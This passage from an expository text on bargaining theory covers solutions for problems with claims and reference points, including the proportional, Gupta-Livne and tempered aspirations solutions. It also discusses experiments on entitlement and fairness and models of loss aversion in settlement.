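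The claim-egalitarian solution also fails both, and it is more sensitive to the higher claim. Under it, raising the better-paid head's claim from 1,660 to 2,000 cuts her colleague's salary from 610 to 440. The constrained Nash solution gives her 1,220 and her colleague 830 in all three cases.

Nash's four conditions, restated for problems with claims, allow both the proportional and the constrained Nash solution. Adding either of the two independence conditions leaves only the constrained Nash solution.

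The proof for irrelevant claims resembles Nash's original one. We first rescale the payoffs so that the constrained Nash point is (1,1). All the feasible outcomes that respect the claims then lie on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. If the feasible set were the whole region on or below that line, and both parties had the larger of the two claims, they would be interchangeable, so each would get 1. Lowering the smaller claim back to its true level doesn't change the solution, because that claim is still at least 1. Removing the outcomes that are not in S leaves (1,1) available, so by Nash's last condition it is still the solution.

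Whether failing these conditions counts against the proportional solution depends on what the claims are. Albizuri and colleagues want to protect small claimants from the influence of big ones, which is a good reason if parties can name any figure they like. In the example with claims of 2 and 4, party 2 could never receive more than half of its claim. Cutting that claim to 2 would move the proportional solution from (0.89, 1.78) to (1.6, 1.6), so the unattainable half lowers party 1's payoff by 0.71. Chun and Thomson's limit on claims removes this problem, but a party can still gain by exaggerating within the limit.

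If the claims are verified, as Gerber assumes, the objection seems much weaker. Someone who lent 300 has lost more than someone who lent 200, and a rule that pays both the same doesn't account for that difference. Any rule that counts every dollar of debt equally will give the small creditor a smaller share when the large creditor is owed more.

The constrained Nash solution also does little to address the complaint about the standard model that led to claims. In the firm, it makes the better-paid head bear the entire cut of 440. If the two promises had been 1,300 and 1,190, neither limit would matter and both heads would get 1,025, the same as if the firm had promised nothing. Under this solution, a party can also lose when S grows, and those who remain can lose when someone else leaves with nothing. Neither can happen under the proportional solution.

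### Gains that nobody collects

The efficiency condition in Chun and Thomson's theorem is weak. It rules out an outcome only if *everyone* could do better, so it permits outcomes at which one party could gain without making the others worse off. Marco Gil (1994) points out in *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* that both the proportional solution and the extended claim-egalitarian solution can select such outcomes.

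For example, suppose an agreement among three parties would release a fund of 100 for parties 1 and 2 to share, and a separate grant of up to 60 that only party 3 can use. They claim 100, 100 and 60, and get nothing without an agreement. The proportional solution raises their payoffs in proportion to their claims until the fund runs out, so they get 50, 50 and 30. Half of the grant remains unused, although party 3 could take it without affecting anyone. The claim-egalitarian solution is worse, because each party must get 50 less than its claim, which leaves party 3 with only 10.

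Marco Gil's remedy is to extend each solution *lexicographically*, that is, in steps. When some parties can gain no more, they keep what they have and the others continue to gain. In the example, both extended solutions give the parties 50, 50 and 60.

With this remedy, the solution is no longer monotonic, as Lombardi and Yoshihara (2008) note for the proportional case in *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*. Suppose party 3 becomes able to pass its grant on, so that the parties can divide the combined 160 in any way that gives party 3 no more than 60. Everything that was possible before is still possible, but the line towards the claims now reaches 61.5, 61.5 and 36.9, which uses up all the money. Under the extended solution, party 3 drops from 60 to 36.9 because it can now help the others.

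No extension can avoid the conflict between full efficiency and the guarantee that nobody loses when opportunities grow. A fully efficient solution, which captures every possible gain, also meets the weaker efficiency condition. If it met the other three conditions as well, then by the theorem it would be the proportional solution, which doesn't capture every gain.

With two parties, a convex S and claims no higher than the ideal payoffs, the proportional solution leaves no available payoff unused, so the choice doesn't arise. Albizuri and colleagues avoid the choice in larger groups by considering only feasible sets in which a party can always give up some payoff to benefit everyone else.

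### When the parties cannot toss a coin

The assumption that S is convex depends on the parties being able to toss a coin between two agreements, and Lombardi and Yoshihara give reasons to doubt that they always can. Some people do not judge lotteries by their average payoff, and in some negotiations a lottery would be unreasonable or unworkable. Contracts with an employee whose effort the employer can't observe also generally produce a nonconvex set, unless the contract can include a lottery.

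Chun and Thomson's theorem still holds after this change, and Lombardi and Yoshihara strengthen the case for the proportional solution. They replace monotonicity with a version of Nash's last condition, which says that if S shrinks but a chosen outcome remains, the parties still choose it. As we saw, this allows the constrained Nash solution when sets are convex. If the theory must also cover nonconvex sets, only the proportional solution remains possible.

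Suppose two parties each claim 10, get nothing if they disagree, and must choose between agreements worth (10,3) and (4,10). They can throw payoff away but can't toss a coin. The proportional solution is (4,4), the highest feasible point with equal payoffs. Adding every point up to (10,4) to the feasible set S makes it symmetric, so the parties must get equal payoffs, and weak efficiency then selects (4,4). That point also belongs to the original set, so it must be the solution there too. The constrained Nash solution fails at the symmetric step because it would pick the two unequal corners, (10,4) and (4,10).

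The same example shows how much the theorem depends on weak efficiency. At (4,4), party 2 could get 10 instead of 4 without party 1 losing anything, so it is hard to imagine a sensible arbitrator recommending that outcome. A lexicographic extension would choose (4,10), and if the parties could toss a coin, the proportional solution would give each about 6.8. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what the four conditions imply together than of what the parties should do.

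Lombardi and Yoshihara also characterise the proportional solution through what they call solidarity. If S changes but the old outcome still leaves no unused gains, any move away from it would hurt someone, so the parties should keep it. Herrero's earlier working paper (1993) also gave axioms for the adjusted proportional solution that do not require convexity.

### Proportional to what?

A claims point adds only information about payoffs to the standard model, so the objection to welfarism still applies. In *Bargaining with Claims in Economic Environments*, Herrero (1998) raises this objection for problems with claims, noting that people's views about justice vary with the kind of problem they face.

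If both department heads value points at face amount, the proportional solution gives the better-paid head 1,367, or 82 percent of her promised salary. If she is instead risk averse and her payoff is the square root of her salary, the allocation changes. The proportional solution gives each head the same fraction of the payoff from their promised salary, so she now gets 1,312 and her colleague gets 738. These are 79 percent of her promised salary and 89 percent of his, although the promises and the budget have not changed.

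Herrero tried to justify the proportional solution without assuming from the start that only payoffs matter. She describes each problem by the goods available, the parties' claims on them and their tastes. Her main condition concerns goods that only one party wants. If the parties hand these out first and then divide the rest, taking into account what each has already received, the division of the rest should not change. Applied to problems with any number of goods, this condition implies that only payoffs matter. Together with conditions like Chun and Thomson's, it again singles out the proportional solution.

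Herrero herself calls the requirement that only payoffs matter extremely strong, because it has to hold even between problems with different numbers of goods. It also excludes proportional division in its simplest sense, so a rule that cuts every salary by the same percentage, regardless of the employees' attitudes to risk, is not a solution in Chun and Thomson's sense.

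## What if the second reference point is an outcome both sides could have?

Parties often share a reference point more modest than incompatible claims, such as an interim agreement they already work under, a precedent from a similar case or a norm they both accept. They could carry on with it, and they negotiate over how much they can improve on it.

Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, made an early attempt to model this by letting the outcome depend on the status quo as well as on the threat point. They also dropped the symmetry condition, and they ended up with a whole class of solutions that no simple formula describes. Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, arrived at a single solution. They added to S and d a *reference outcome*, r, with three properties:

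- It is better for the parties than d.
- It is not efficient, so the parties can still improve on it.
- All the parties agree that the final outcome should be an improvement on it.

The last property is what makes r a floor and not just another feasible point.

### Two ways to use an interim agreement

Consider two workshops that share 150 hours of machine time and 150 hours of labour. Each unit of payoff for the first workshop takes one hour of machine time and two of labour. Each unit for the second takes two hours of machine time and one of labour. The feasible payoffs are therefore those that satisfy

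x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 150 (machine time)

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 150 (labour)

If the workshops fail to agree, neither can operate, so d is (0,0). Neither could get more than 75, so the ideal point a is (75,75), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 50 each. But during the talks they have been working under an interim agreement that gives the first workshop 40 and the second 10, so the second reference point r is (40,10).

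The Gupta-Livne solution is the last feasible point on the line from r to the ideal point:

x = r + t(a − r), with the largest t that keeps x in S

The points on this line are (40 + 35t, 10 + 65t). Labour runs out first, when t is 4/9, so the workshops get about 55.6 and 38.9. Each ends up 4/9 of the way from its interim payoff to the most it could hope for.

Balakrishnan, Gomez and Vohra (2011), in *The Tempered Aspirations solution for bargaining problems with a reference point*, use r differently. They still measure gains from d, but they argue that a prominent reference point moderates what negotiators hope for. Someone who accepts the interim agreement no longer expects to push the other side all the way down to its disagreement payoff. So they replace the ideal point with a point b, which lists the most each party could get if the other kept its *reference* payoff. If the second workshop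 keeps its 10, the first can reach 70. If the first keeps its 40, the second can reach 55. The *tempered aspirations solution* is the last feasible point on the line from d to b:

x = d + t(b − d), with the largest t that keeps x in S

This point is about (53.8, 42.3), on the line from (0,0) to (70,55). As Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, we can also see it as Chun and Thomson's proportional solution with b as the claims point. This avoids one difficulty with claims, because b follows from S and r, so nobody has to state or prove it.

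The reference outcome can thus affect where the parties measure from, how much they hope for, or both. *Between anchors and aspirations* builds a family of solutions with one parameter for each of these two effects. In the workshop example, the four extreme combinations are:

| | Hopes based on d | Hopes based on r |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains measured from d** | Kalai-Smorodinsky: (50, 50) | Tempered aspirations: (53.8, 42.3) |
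| **Gains measured from r** | Gupta-Livne: (55.6, 38.9) | Kalai-Smorodinsky with r in place of d: (57.1, 35.7) |

When two parties are just dividing money, the two new solutions give the same result. If the two department heads in the firm with 2,050 points have been drawing interim pay of 1,000 and 500, both solutions give them 1,222 and 828. The ideal point is the reflection of d across the frontier, the line x₁ + x₂ = 2,050, and b is the reflection of r. The line from r to the ideal point is therefore the reflection of the line from d to b, so the two lines meet on the frontier. The solutions can differ only if the frontier bends, as it does for the workshops, or if there are more than two parties.

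The lower-paid head gets 328 of the 550 points that the interim pay left over, and his better-paid colleague gets 222. Each gains the same fraction of the distance from their floor to their ideal payoff, and she gains less because her higher floor puts her closer to her ideal. Her advantage falls from 500 points in the interim agreement to 394.

With three parties, the tempered aspirations solution can give someone less than the floor. Suppose three people divide 100, get nothing if they disagree, and have interim payoffs of 60, 10 and 10. The 20 left over could go to any one of them, so b is (80, 30, 30), and scaling this down to a total of 100 gives about 57.1, 21.4 and 21.4. The first person gets less than her interim payoff of 60. The Gupta-Livne solution starts from r and only raises payoffs, so she gets 63.6.

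### What the floor protects

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party can lose when S grows. A reference outcome doesn't prevent this, but it can limit the loss. Suppose machine time becomes unlimited, so that only labour matters. The second workshop could now get as much as 150, and the first workshop's Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff drops from 50 to 37.5, below its interim 40. The Gupta-Livne and tempered aspirations solutions both move to (50,50), since the frontier is now straight. The first workshop still loses under these two solutions, but its payoff stays well above 40.

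The floor also reduces the value of a good fallback in this example. Under the original limits, giving the first workshop a fallback worth 20 raises its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff by 4.6. The same fallback raises its payoff by 1.6 under tempered aspirations and by 1.2 under Gupta-Livne, because the Gupta-Livne solution depends on the fallback only through the other workshop's ideal payoff.

These benefits depend on both workshops accepting r, but the second would get 50 if nobody mentioned the interim agreement and gets only 42.3 or 38.9 once the agreement counts. If the interim payoffs had been 10 and 40 instead, the first workshop would have the same reason to object. Gupta and Livne rule out this objection by requiring everyone to agree that the final outcome should improve on r. That requirement seems reasonable if the parties negotiated the interim agreement themselves and understood that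 it would count later. It is much less reasonable if one of them accepted poor interim terms only to keep the talks going. A party that expects the interim terms to become a floor for the other side may also refuse any interim agreement.

### The same axioms with different reference points

Could the axioms tell us which reference point to use? Thomson (1978), in *A Class of Solution to Bargaining Problems*, found that generalising Nash's last condition and keeping the other three gives a class of solutions instead of one. Thomson (1981), in *A class of solutions to bargaining problems*, introduced the *reference function*, a rule that assigns a reference point to every bargaining problem. The reference point summarises whatever the parties or an arbitrator consider essential about the problem.

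Gerber extended this idea to problems with claims and to any number of parties. She took familiar axioms and restated them with a reference point in place of d. Monotonicity, for instance, now says that nobody should lose when S grows while the *reference point* stays the same. She then proved three theorems, one for each way of using the point:

| How the parties use the reference point | Reference point | Solution |
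|---|---|---|
| Equal gains or losses from it | d | Egalitarian |
| | The claims point | Claim-egalitarian |
| | The ideal point | Equal-loss |
| Largest product of gains from it | d | Nash |
| Movement from it towards a second point | d, towards the ideal point | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| | d, towards the claims point | Proportional |
| | What the others' claims leave, or d if higher, towards the claims point | Adjusted proportional |

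Within each group, the solutions satisfy the same axioms and differ only in the reference point. The same theorem applies to the equal-loss solution, which Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988, and the egalitarian solution, although the two look like opposites. Gerber's requirements for the reference function are mild. For example, if we rescale the payoffs, the reference point should be rescaled in the same way.

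One of Gerber's examples places the reference point anywhere on the line between d and the claims point, then gives everyone the same gain or loss from it. In the firm, where the claims are the old salaries of 1,660 and 830, starting from d gives each head 1,025 points. Starting from the claims gives them 1,440 and 610, and starting halfway gives 1,232.5 and 817.5. An arbitrator can therefore award the previously better-paid head any salary between 1,025 and 1,440 and justify it with the same axioms.

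*Reference Functions and Balanced Concessions in Bargaining* adds another candidate, the centre of gravity of the feasible set. This point has the advantage of depending on every feasible outcome, but the axioms give no reason to prefer it to the other candidates.

Gerber took the reference function as given and did not try to defend any particular one, on the grounds that real situations often have focal points that an arbitrator, a group or a whole society can perceive. She also conjectured that axioms will never single out one reference function unless one of them more or less prescribes the answer, because a reference point is usually inefficient and often not even feasible. Efficiency, which is a great help in identifying a solution, is therefore no help in identifying the reference point. She expected axioms to narrow the choice to a range at best.

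I think this is the most important result for anyone who wants to bring history into bargaining theory. The two workshops disagreed about whether the interim agreement should count, not about whether to divide proportionally or equally. The theorems don't address whether the interim agreement should count.

We can't avoid the problem by dropping the reference point. Conley, McLean and Wilkie showed that no rule based only on the set of possible payoffs satisfies the standard bargaining axioms. A reference point gives us a baseline for comparing the parties' gains. *Endogenous reference points in bargaining* lets the parties choose their own reference points strategically, but this turns the choice into another contest.

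### Choosing the reference point and the solution together

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, dropped the assumption that somebody has to supply the reference point first. In his example, two roommates in the only available apartment in town are negotiating over cleaning, cooking, music and guests. Any rule they adopt has to be self-enforcing, meaning neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. If the talks fail, neither can move out, so they will settle into some self-enforcing routine anyway. Nobody can say in advance which one, so there is no disagreement point.

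Vartiainen's method therefore picks a *pair* of feasible outcomes, a solution s and a reference outcome r, using only the set of possible payoffs. He extended Nash's four conditions to such pairs. Efficiency applies only to s, while the conditions on changes of scale and on disappearing options apply to the pair as a whole. Symmetry now requires that, in a symmetric set, some chosen pair gives the roommates equal payoffs at both s and r. Only one method satisfies all four:

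choose s and r to maximise (s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂), with s at least as good as r for both

The proof applies Nash's argument at both ends of the set. We rescale the payoffs so that the best pair is s = (1,1) and r = (−1,−1). The whole set then fits inside a symmetric rectangle that touches it at s on one side and at r on the opposite side. Symmetry and efficiency imply that the rectangle's solution is (1,1). Its reference outcome must lie on the diagonal, and Vartiainen shows that it must be at the far end, (−1,−1). By the condition on disappearing options, the original set then has the same solution and reference outcome.

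Suppose the roommates have two good routines, worth (8,4) and (4,8), and two bad ones, worth (2,0) and (0,3), and that they can alternate between routines or toss a coin. The payoffs add up to 12 in either good routine and in any mixture of the two. The product is largest when both roommates gain the same amount over the outcome with the lowest total, which is (2,0). Each gains 5, so the solution is (7,5), and they follow the first good routine three quarters of the time and the second the rest.

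If the value of the second bad routine drops from (0,3) to (0,1), it has the lowest total and becomes the reference outcome, so the solution moves to (5.5, 6.5). The second roommate gains 1.5 because a routine that neither wanted became *worse* for her. The solution jumps when a different routine becomes the worst, and Vartiainen acknowledges that his method is not continuous.

It is also hard to see why failed talks would lead to that routine in particular. Vartiainen describes r as the outcome the roommates would end up with if they didn't cooperate, and he criticises earlier work on arbitration for not explaining why its disagreement point would come about. His theorem has the same gap. Roommates who can't agree on a cleaning schedule may well drift into some tolerable routine, but the theorem only identifies the reference outcome that fits his axioms and doesn't explain why they would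 end up there.

The choice of axioms also matters. Vartiainen mentions an alternative based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which draws a line between the best and the worst payoffs each party could get. In the first version of the roommates' problem, this alternative gives (6,6) with (1.2, 1.2) as the reference outcome. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011), in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, developed a different extension of the same solution and gave axioms for it. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that their construction would also work with other classical solutions. With the egalitarian solution, the results would often be inefficient. Its lexicographic version would restore efficiency but select infinitely many pairs.

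None of these methods can determine which precedent or interim agreement should count, because they use only the possible payoffs. If we apply Vartiainen's method to the two workshops and assume that payoffs can't fall below zero, the reference outcome is (0,0) and the solution is (50,50). The interim agreement of 40 and 10 has no effect, and the second workshop gets what it would have asked for.

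## Do people divide by claims that can no longer be met?

Experiments can show whether people let an old promise count in a negotiation, although axioms can't settle whether it should. Gächter and Riedl designed their firm with 2,050 points for such an experiment. Ninety first-year students in Vienna played the two department heads for money.

### A quiz, two dice and a smaller budget

Gächter and Riedl formed 45 anonymous pairs. Each student had eight minutes to answer 16 general knowledge questions. The one with more correct answers in each pair earned a claim to the salary of 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. The students learned who had won but not by how much. Each pair then rolled two dice. A total of 11 or 12 meant the firm would pay the old salaries in full, which gave the students a reason to take the quiz seriously. All but one pair rolled a lower total, which cut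 the budget to 2,050 points and left the two students to divide it themselves.

Before the talks, each student privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. The pair then had 15 minutes to exchange offers over a computer network, in any order. They could attach messages, but an experimenter removed threats and anything that revealed the sender's identity. If they failed to agree in time, each got only a small fee for showing up.

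Once the budget had fallen, the quiz winner and the loser had equal bargaining power. Both would get nothing if bargaining broke down, both could make an offer at any moment, and neither could collect the old salary. In earlier experiments with equally matched bargainers and no claims, almost every pair split the money equally. So if the winners got more, the claims were the likely reason. Gächter and Riedl also checked the other possible reason, that people who do well in quizzes bargain better, and found no link between the number of correct answers and either concessions or final shares.

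### What the pairs agreed

On average, the students thought it fair for the winner to get 62.8 percent of the budget. The most popular answer was two thirds, the proportional split, and only a few students chose an equal split. The losers privately thought, on average, that the winner should get 61.6 percent, which left 38.4 percent for themselves.

The agreements were close to these judgments. Winners got 60.5 percent on average, and only 11 percent of the agreements were equal splits. The average is near the 59.5 percent that the equal awards rule would give, but few pairs seem to have been applying that rule, since the most common agreement again gave the winner two thirds.

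Both sides made opening offers that were better for themselves than what they considered fair. Winners who made an opening offer thought 66.7 percent was a fair share for the winner and asked for 71.6 percent. Losers who made one thought 61.1 percent was fair for the winner and offered 52.4 percent. Still, many losers accepted the winner's claim in their messages. In 13 of the 28 messages in which losers argued about fairness, they wrote that the better performer should get more.

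In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the budget. When these pairs reached an agreement, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the other pairs. An extra ten percentage points of difference between the two students' judgments was associated with a delay of about two and a half minutes. Many agreements came in the last minute, as is common in bargaining experiments. The pairs who settled then had judgments 5.2 points apart on average, compared with 0.3 points for those who settled earlier.

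Seven pairs never agreed. Their judgments were 4.8 points apart, compared with 2 points for the pairs that settled, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance. The opening offers are better evidence, since they were 27.6 points apart in the pairs that failed and 13.7 in the pairs that settled. Students with more demanding views of fairness also tended to make more demanding offers.

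If we count the failures as zero, the average winner earned 50.9 percent of the budget and the average loser 33.2 percent. If every pair had split the money equally, the winners would have earned about as much and the losers much more. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm done by the claims, because a failure rate of 16 percent is normal in such experiments and some pairs might have failed anyway.

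### Why was there so little self-serving bias?

People often unconsciously adjust their view of what is fair towards what benefits them, which is known as *self-serving bias*. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, measured bargainers' fairness judgments to test whether this bias causes talks to fail. Gächter and Riedl adapted their arbitrator question from that study and were surprised by how little bias they found. Winners' and losers' answers differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, which was barely significant. The same students were biased about other things, since even the losers rated their own general knowledge as above average.

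A likely reason is that these claims left little to interpret. The firm had stated both salaries, one was exactly twice the other, and the quiz results had determined who would get which. In most disputes about past rights, the parties can choose which history to emphasise, so there is much more room for bias.

Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance information, production uncertainty, and subjective entitlements in bargaining*, studied entitlements that came from joint production instead of an announced salary. When the bargainers had no information about performance, their views of what they deserved were mostly compatible and they usually split the surplus equally. When they had this information, they formed strong, conflicting entitlements, which affected their opening proposals, their concessions and how long they bargained, and led to unequal agreements.

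Gächter and Riedl tested whether it helps if people decide what is fair before they know which side they will be on. They had another 22 pairs answer the arbitrator question before taking the quiz. The bias disappeared, with future winners and losers giving 61.8 and 62.3 percent, but bargaining did not become any easier. Five pairs failed to agree, and the others took 718 seconds on average. The early judgments also didn't predict anyone's offers, concessions or agreements, whereas the judgments in the main experiment had predicted all three.

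Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a judgment of fairness they make once they know their own position, but not to one they made earlier. The causation could also run the other way in the main experiment, since a winner who already plans to hold out for 70 percent may decide that 70 percent is fair. In either case, an impartial opinion that someone writes down privately and can later ignore seems to have little influence on the talks. An opinion that both sides stated openly might have more, but the experiment did not test this.

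### Larger claims and equal splits

The first experiment used only one pair of claims. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, used two, with the same budget of 2,050 points. Forty new pairs took a quiz and bargained, while 59 other students read a description of the problem and said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The table gives the winner's share in percent:

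| Claims | Proportional rule | Equal awards rule | Judged fair | Agreed, on average | Standard deviation of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 11.5 |

Another 24 students bargained without any quiz or claims, and every agreement they reached was an equal split. This confirms that the claims caused the unequal agreements in the other groups.

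The size of the claims, however, made almost no difference to the bargainers. Raising the winner's claim from 1,640 to 1,980 points, and lowering the loser's to match, raised the share that outsiders considered fair by about ten percentage points, but it raised the average agreed share by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Losers with a claim of 510 got about 850 points on average when they reached an agreement, although no rule for claims problems gives anyone more than their claim. The bargainers seem to have treated the claims as a reason to depart from an equal split, but not as a limit on what the loser could get.

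Gächter and Riedl explain this by competing focal points. A proportional split stands out because of the claims, and an equal split stands out because both sides would get nothing if they failed to agree. The more unequal the claims, the further apart these two splits are. With claims of 1,980 and 510, nine of the 22 agreements were exactly equal, compared with one of nine under the less unequal claims, and the agreements varied twice as much. Six of 28 pairs failed to agree under the more unequal claims and three of 12 under the less unequal ones, so the larger gap did not clearly lead to more failures. In Bolton and Karagözoğlu's terms, a bigger claim added very little soft leverage in this experiment.

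### When claims help people coordinate

Claims are more useful when an equal split isn't available. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, had 300 students in Alicante play in groups of three, with claims of 49, 46 and 5 on a sum of 20. In each round of one game, every player chose the proportional, equal awards or equal losses rule. Players whose choice won a majority received what that rule gave them, and anyone else paid a small fine. Players had a strong reason to choose the same rule, but the game gave them no reason to prefer any particular rule.

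The groups settled on the proportional rule. When the players saw only a table of payoffs, all three chose it in 28 percent of the first ten rounds and 66 percent of the last ten. When the instructions described the game as the bankruptcy of a bank, these figures rose to 55 and 89 percent. The groups almost never agreed on either of the other rules.

Part of this result may be due to the numbers used. The proportional rule was best for the player who claimed 46 and second best for the other two, so it was a natural compromise whatever anyone thought about fairness. But this was true both with and without the bankruptcy story, so it doesn't explain why the story helped so much.

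Herrero and colleagues also tested three games in which one player could impose a particular rule on the group. In one, the player with the smallest claim could impose equal awards, and in another, the player with the largest claim could impose equal losses. The outcome matched the powerful player's preferred rule in at least 96 percent of rounds, with or without a story. The students used the claims to choose a rule only when no player could impose one. This is an important limit on the Vienna results, because Gächter and Riedl had deliberately made the two sides equally strong.

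Other features of the Vienna experiments may have given the claims more influence than they would have elsewhere. The students had earned their claims, and nobody could argue that the other side had obtained its claim unfairly. The whole budget was worth about 15 euros, so respecting the winner's claim cost the loser only a few euros. Because threats were banned, a loser couldn't write that she would reject anything less than half. In the main experiment, the experimenters asked about fairness just before the talks, which may have kept the claims in everyone's mind.

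Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (Gächter and Riedl, 2002) cites a study by Max Bazerman in which past wages were a very important argument in wage arbitration, and mentions New York City tenants who sometimes violently resisted increases in their low, regulated rents. These cases involve much more money than laboratory experiments, but it is harder to separate a sense of entitlement from legal rights, bargaining power or loss aversion.

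### Judges with nothing at stake

People who don't stand to gain from a division apply claims much more consistently. Gächter and Riedl asked another group of students to rank four division rules. The proportional rule was ranked first by 27 of 31 students under the milder claims and by 19 of 29 under the more unequal ones. The equal split ranked last on average in both cases.

The source of the claims still affects which rule outsiders choose. Herrero and colleagues asked 164 other students to choose a rule for several imaginary cases, all with the same claims of 49, 46 and 5. When the claimants were depositors in a failed bank, 89 percent chose the proportional rule. When the claimants were charities to which the bank had promised money according to their social importance, 46 percent chose the proportional rule and 42 percent chose equal losses.

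Those answers had no consequences for anyone, but *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015) had people divide money that others had actually worked for. In the experiment, 109 students in Norway spent 31 short rounds on tasks such as adding numbers or counting squares, and chose in each round which of five firms to work for. Meeting the target in a round earned them a claim of 15 kroner on that firm. The computer then bankrupted three of each student's five firms, leaving 35, 50 or 65 percent of the money owed.

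Each student also arbitrated other people's claims, usually in four cases. The arbitrators knew both claims and the amount left, which they could divide however they liked. They had no stake in these cases and didn't yet know which of their own firms had failed. From 426 decisions, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 85.4 percent of the arbitrators considered the proportional rule fair. A smaller group followed the equal losses rule, and almost nobody followed the equal awards rule, which was the closest to what bargainers had agreed in the Vienna experiment with two pairs of claims.

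## How does loss aversion change what bargainers will accept?

A claim that nobody can meet may still affect a negotiation, because its holder may feel anything less as a loss. People often give a loss more weight than an equal gain, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. The solutions described so far put the reference point into the rule that picks an outcome. *Reference Dependence in Bargaining Models* (Keskin, 2022) describes another group of models, which put the reference point into the parties' payoffs and then apply an ordinary theory of bargaining.

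In the simplest version, a party that receives x and measures it from a reference point r has the payoff

u(x) = x if x ≥ r

u(x) = x − μ(r − x) if x < r

The number μ measures loss aversion. If μ is 1, each unit of shortfall counts once as money not received and once more as a loss. The resentful department head in the first firm, who lost half a point of payoff for each point below her old salary, had a μ of ½. The payoff changes 1 + μ times as fast below r as above it, and researchers usually report 1 + μ rather than μ.

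People also tend to become less sensitive as a loss grows. The step from losing 10 to losing 20 feels bigger than the step from 110 to 120. To include this *diminishing sensitivity*, we can give a shortfall the payoff

−(1 + μ)(r − x)^β, with β below 1

When people choose between a settlement and a gamble, loss aversion makes them wary of a gamble that could leave them below r, while diminishing sensitivity makes those already below r more willing to gamble. A larger loss would hurt them only a little more, and a win could remove the loss altogether. In experiments with individuals, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of 2.25 for 1 + μ and 0.88 for β. *Loss Aversion and Bargaining* (Shalev, 1997) cites these values in support of its model.

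### A settlement or a fight

Suppose two parties can share 100 or fight over it. A fight destroys 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. A party that cares only about the amount it receives values the fight at 40, so it accepts any settlement of 40 or more. Any settlement that gives each side between 40 and 60 avoids the fight.

Now suppose each party expects 60 and μ is 1. Winning is worth 80 and losing is worth −60, so the fight is worth 10 on average. A settlement of x below 60 is worth 2x − 60, which equals 10 when x is 35. Each party therefore accepts as little as 35, and the range of possible settlements widens to between 35 and 65. This makes a deal easier to find, even though the parties' expectations add up to 120 and can't both be met.

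When losses are linear, as they are here, no party holds out for more than 40. The minimum a party will accept is lowest, at about 27, when the party also expects about 27, and rises back to 40 as the expectation rises to 80. If the party expects more than 80, even a win brings no gain, so μ multiplies everything the party compares and doesn't affect the minimum.

Diminishing sensitivity can reverse the result. Suppose each party expects to win the full 80 and dislikes a shortfall of s by s^0.88. An even chance of falling short by 80 is then as bad as a certain shortfall of 36.4, so each party needs 43.6 to settle. If the dislike is s^0.5, the same gamble is only as bad as a certain shortfall of 20, so each party needs 60. No division of the 100 can then satisfy both, although fighting would destroy a fifth of it. In this example, settlement becomes impossible once the exponent falls below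 about 0.71.

| Each party expects | How a shortfall counts | Least each accepts | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | No extra weight | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 60 | Once more as a loss | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| 60 | Tversky and Kahneman's values | 37.9 | 37.9 to 62.1 |
| 80 | s^0.88 | 43.6 | 43.6 to 56.4 |
| 80 | s^0.5 | 60 | None |

Whether loss aversion makes people fight depends on where the reference point lies and how strongly the parties' sensitivity to further gains and losses declines. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman found, the parties can still settle in this example, even if each expects to win everything that a fight would leave.

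The danger is greater when the costs of fighting are low. *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca, 2025) builds on James Fearon's model of war, in which two sides that are not risk-seeking always have some settlement they both prefer to a costly fight. Maresca gives each side its own best outcome as its reference point, as when two peoples each feel entitled to the whole of a territory. If each side's sensitivity to further losses declines even slightly as its losses grow, the range of settlements disappears once the costs of fighting are low enough. The same happens if the parties overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

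Loss aversion alone can't remove the range in Maresca's model either, but it does narrow the range, because Maresca subtracts the cost of fighting separately instead of counting it as a loss. If the parties gave that cost the same extra weight as their other losses, loss aversion would cancel out, as it does in our example when both sides expect 80.

Maresca concludes that better information and more credible promises may not prevent such conflicts, and that a mediator may have to change what each side regards as a loss. Some experimental evidence supports this. Shalev cites a 1985 study by Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale in which bargainers were more likely to agree when the experimenters described the outcomes as gains rather than losses.

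### Expectations that confirm themselves

The expectations of 60 and 80 in the fight example were arbitrary. Shalev asks which expectations could last. He calculates the parties' payoffs from their reference points, applies the Nash solution, and then checks whether the parties get what they expected. If they do, he calls the reference points *self-supporting*.

Suppose two parties divide 100, get nothing if they fail to agree, and both have a μ of 1. If they expect a split of 60 and 40, they will agree on it. The first party's payoff is 60 with the agreement and −60 without it, so its gain is 120. The second party's gain is 80. Moving one unit to the second party would reduce the first party's gain by 2 and increase the second's by only 1, which lowers the product of the gains from 9,600 to 9,558. Moving one unit the other way lowers it further, to 9,438.

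In this example, every division that gives each party at least a third is self-supporting. An unequal division can therefore continue just because both parties are used to it, even if neither thinks the other has a right to it.

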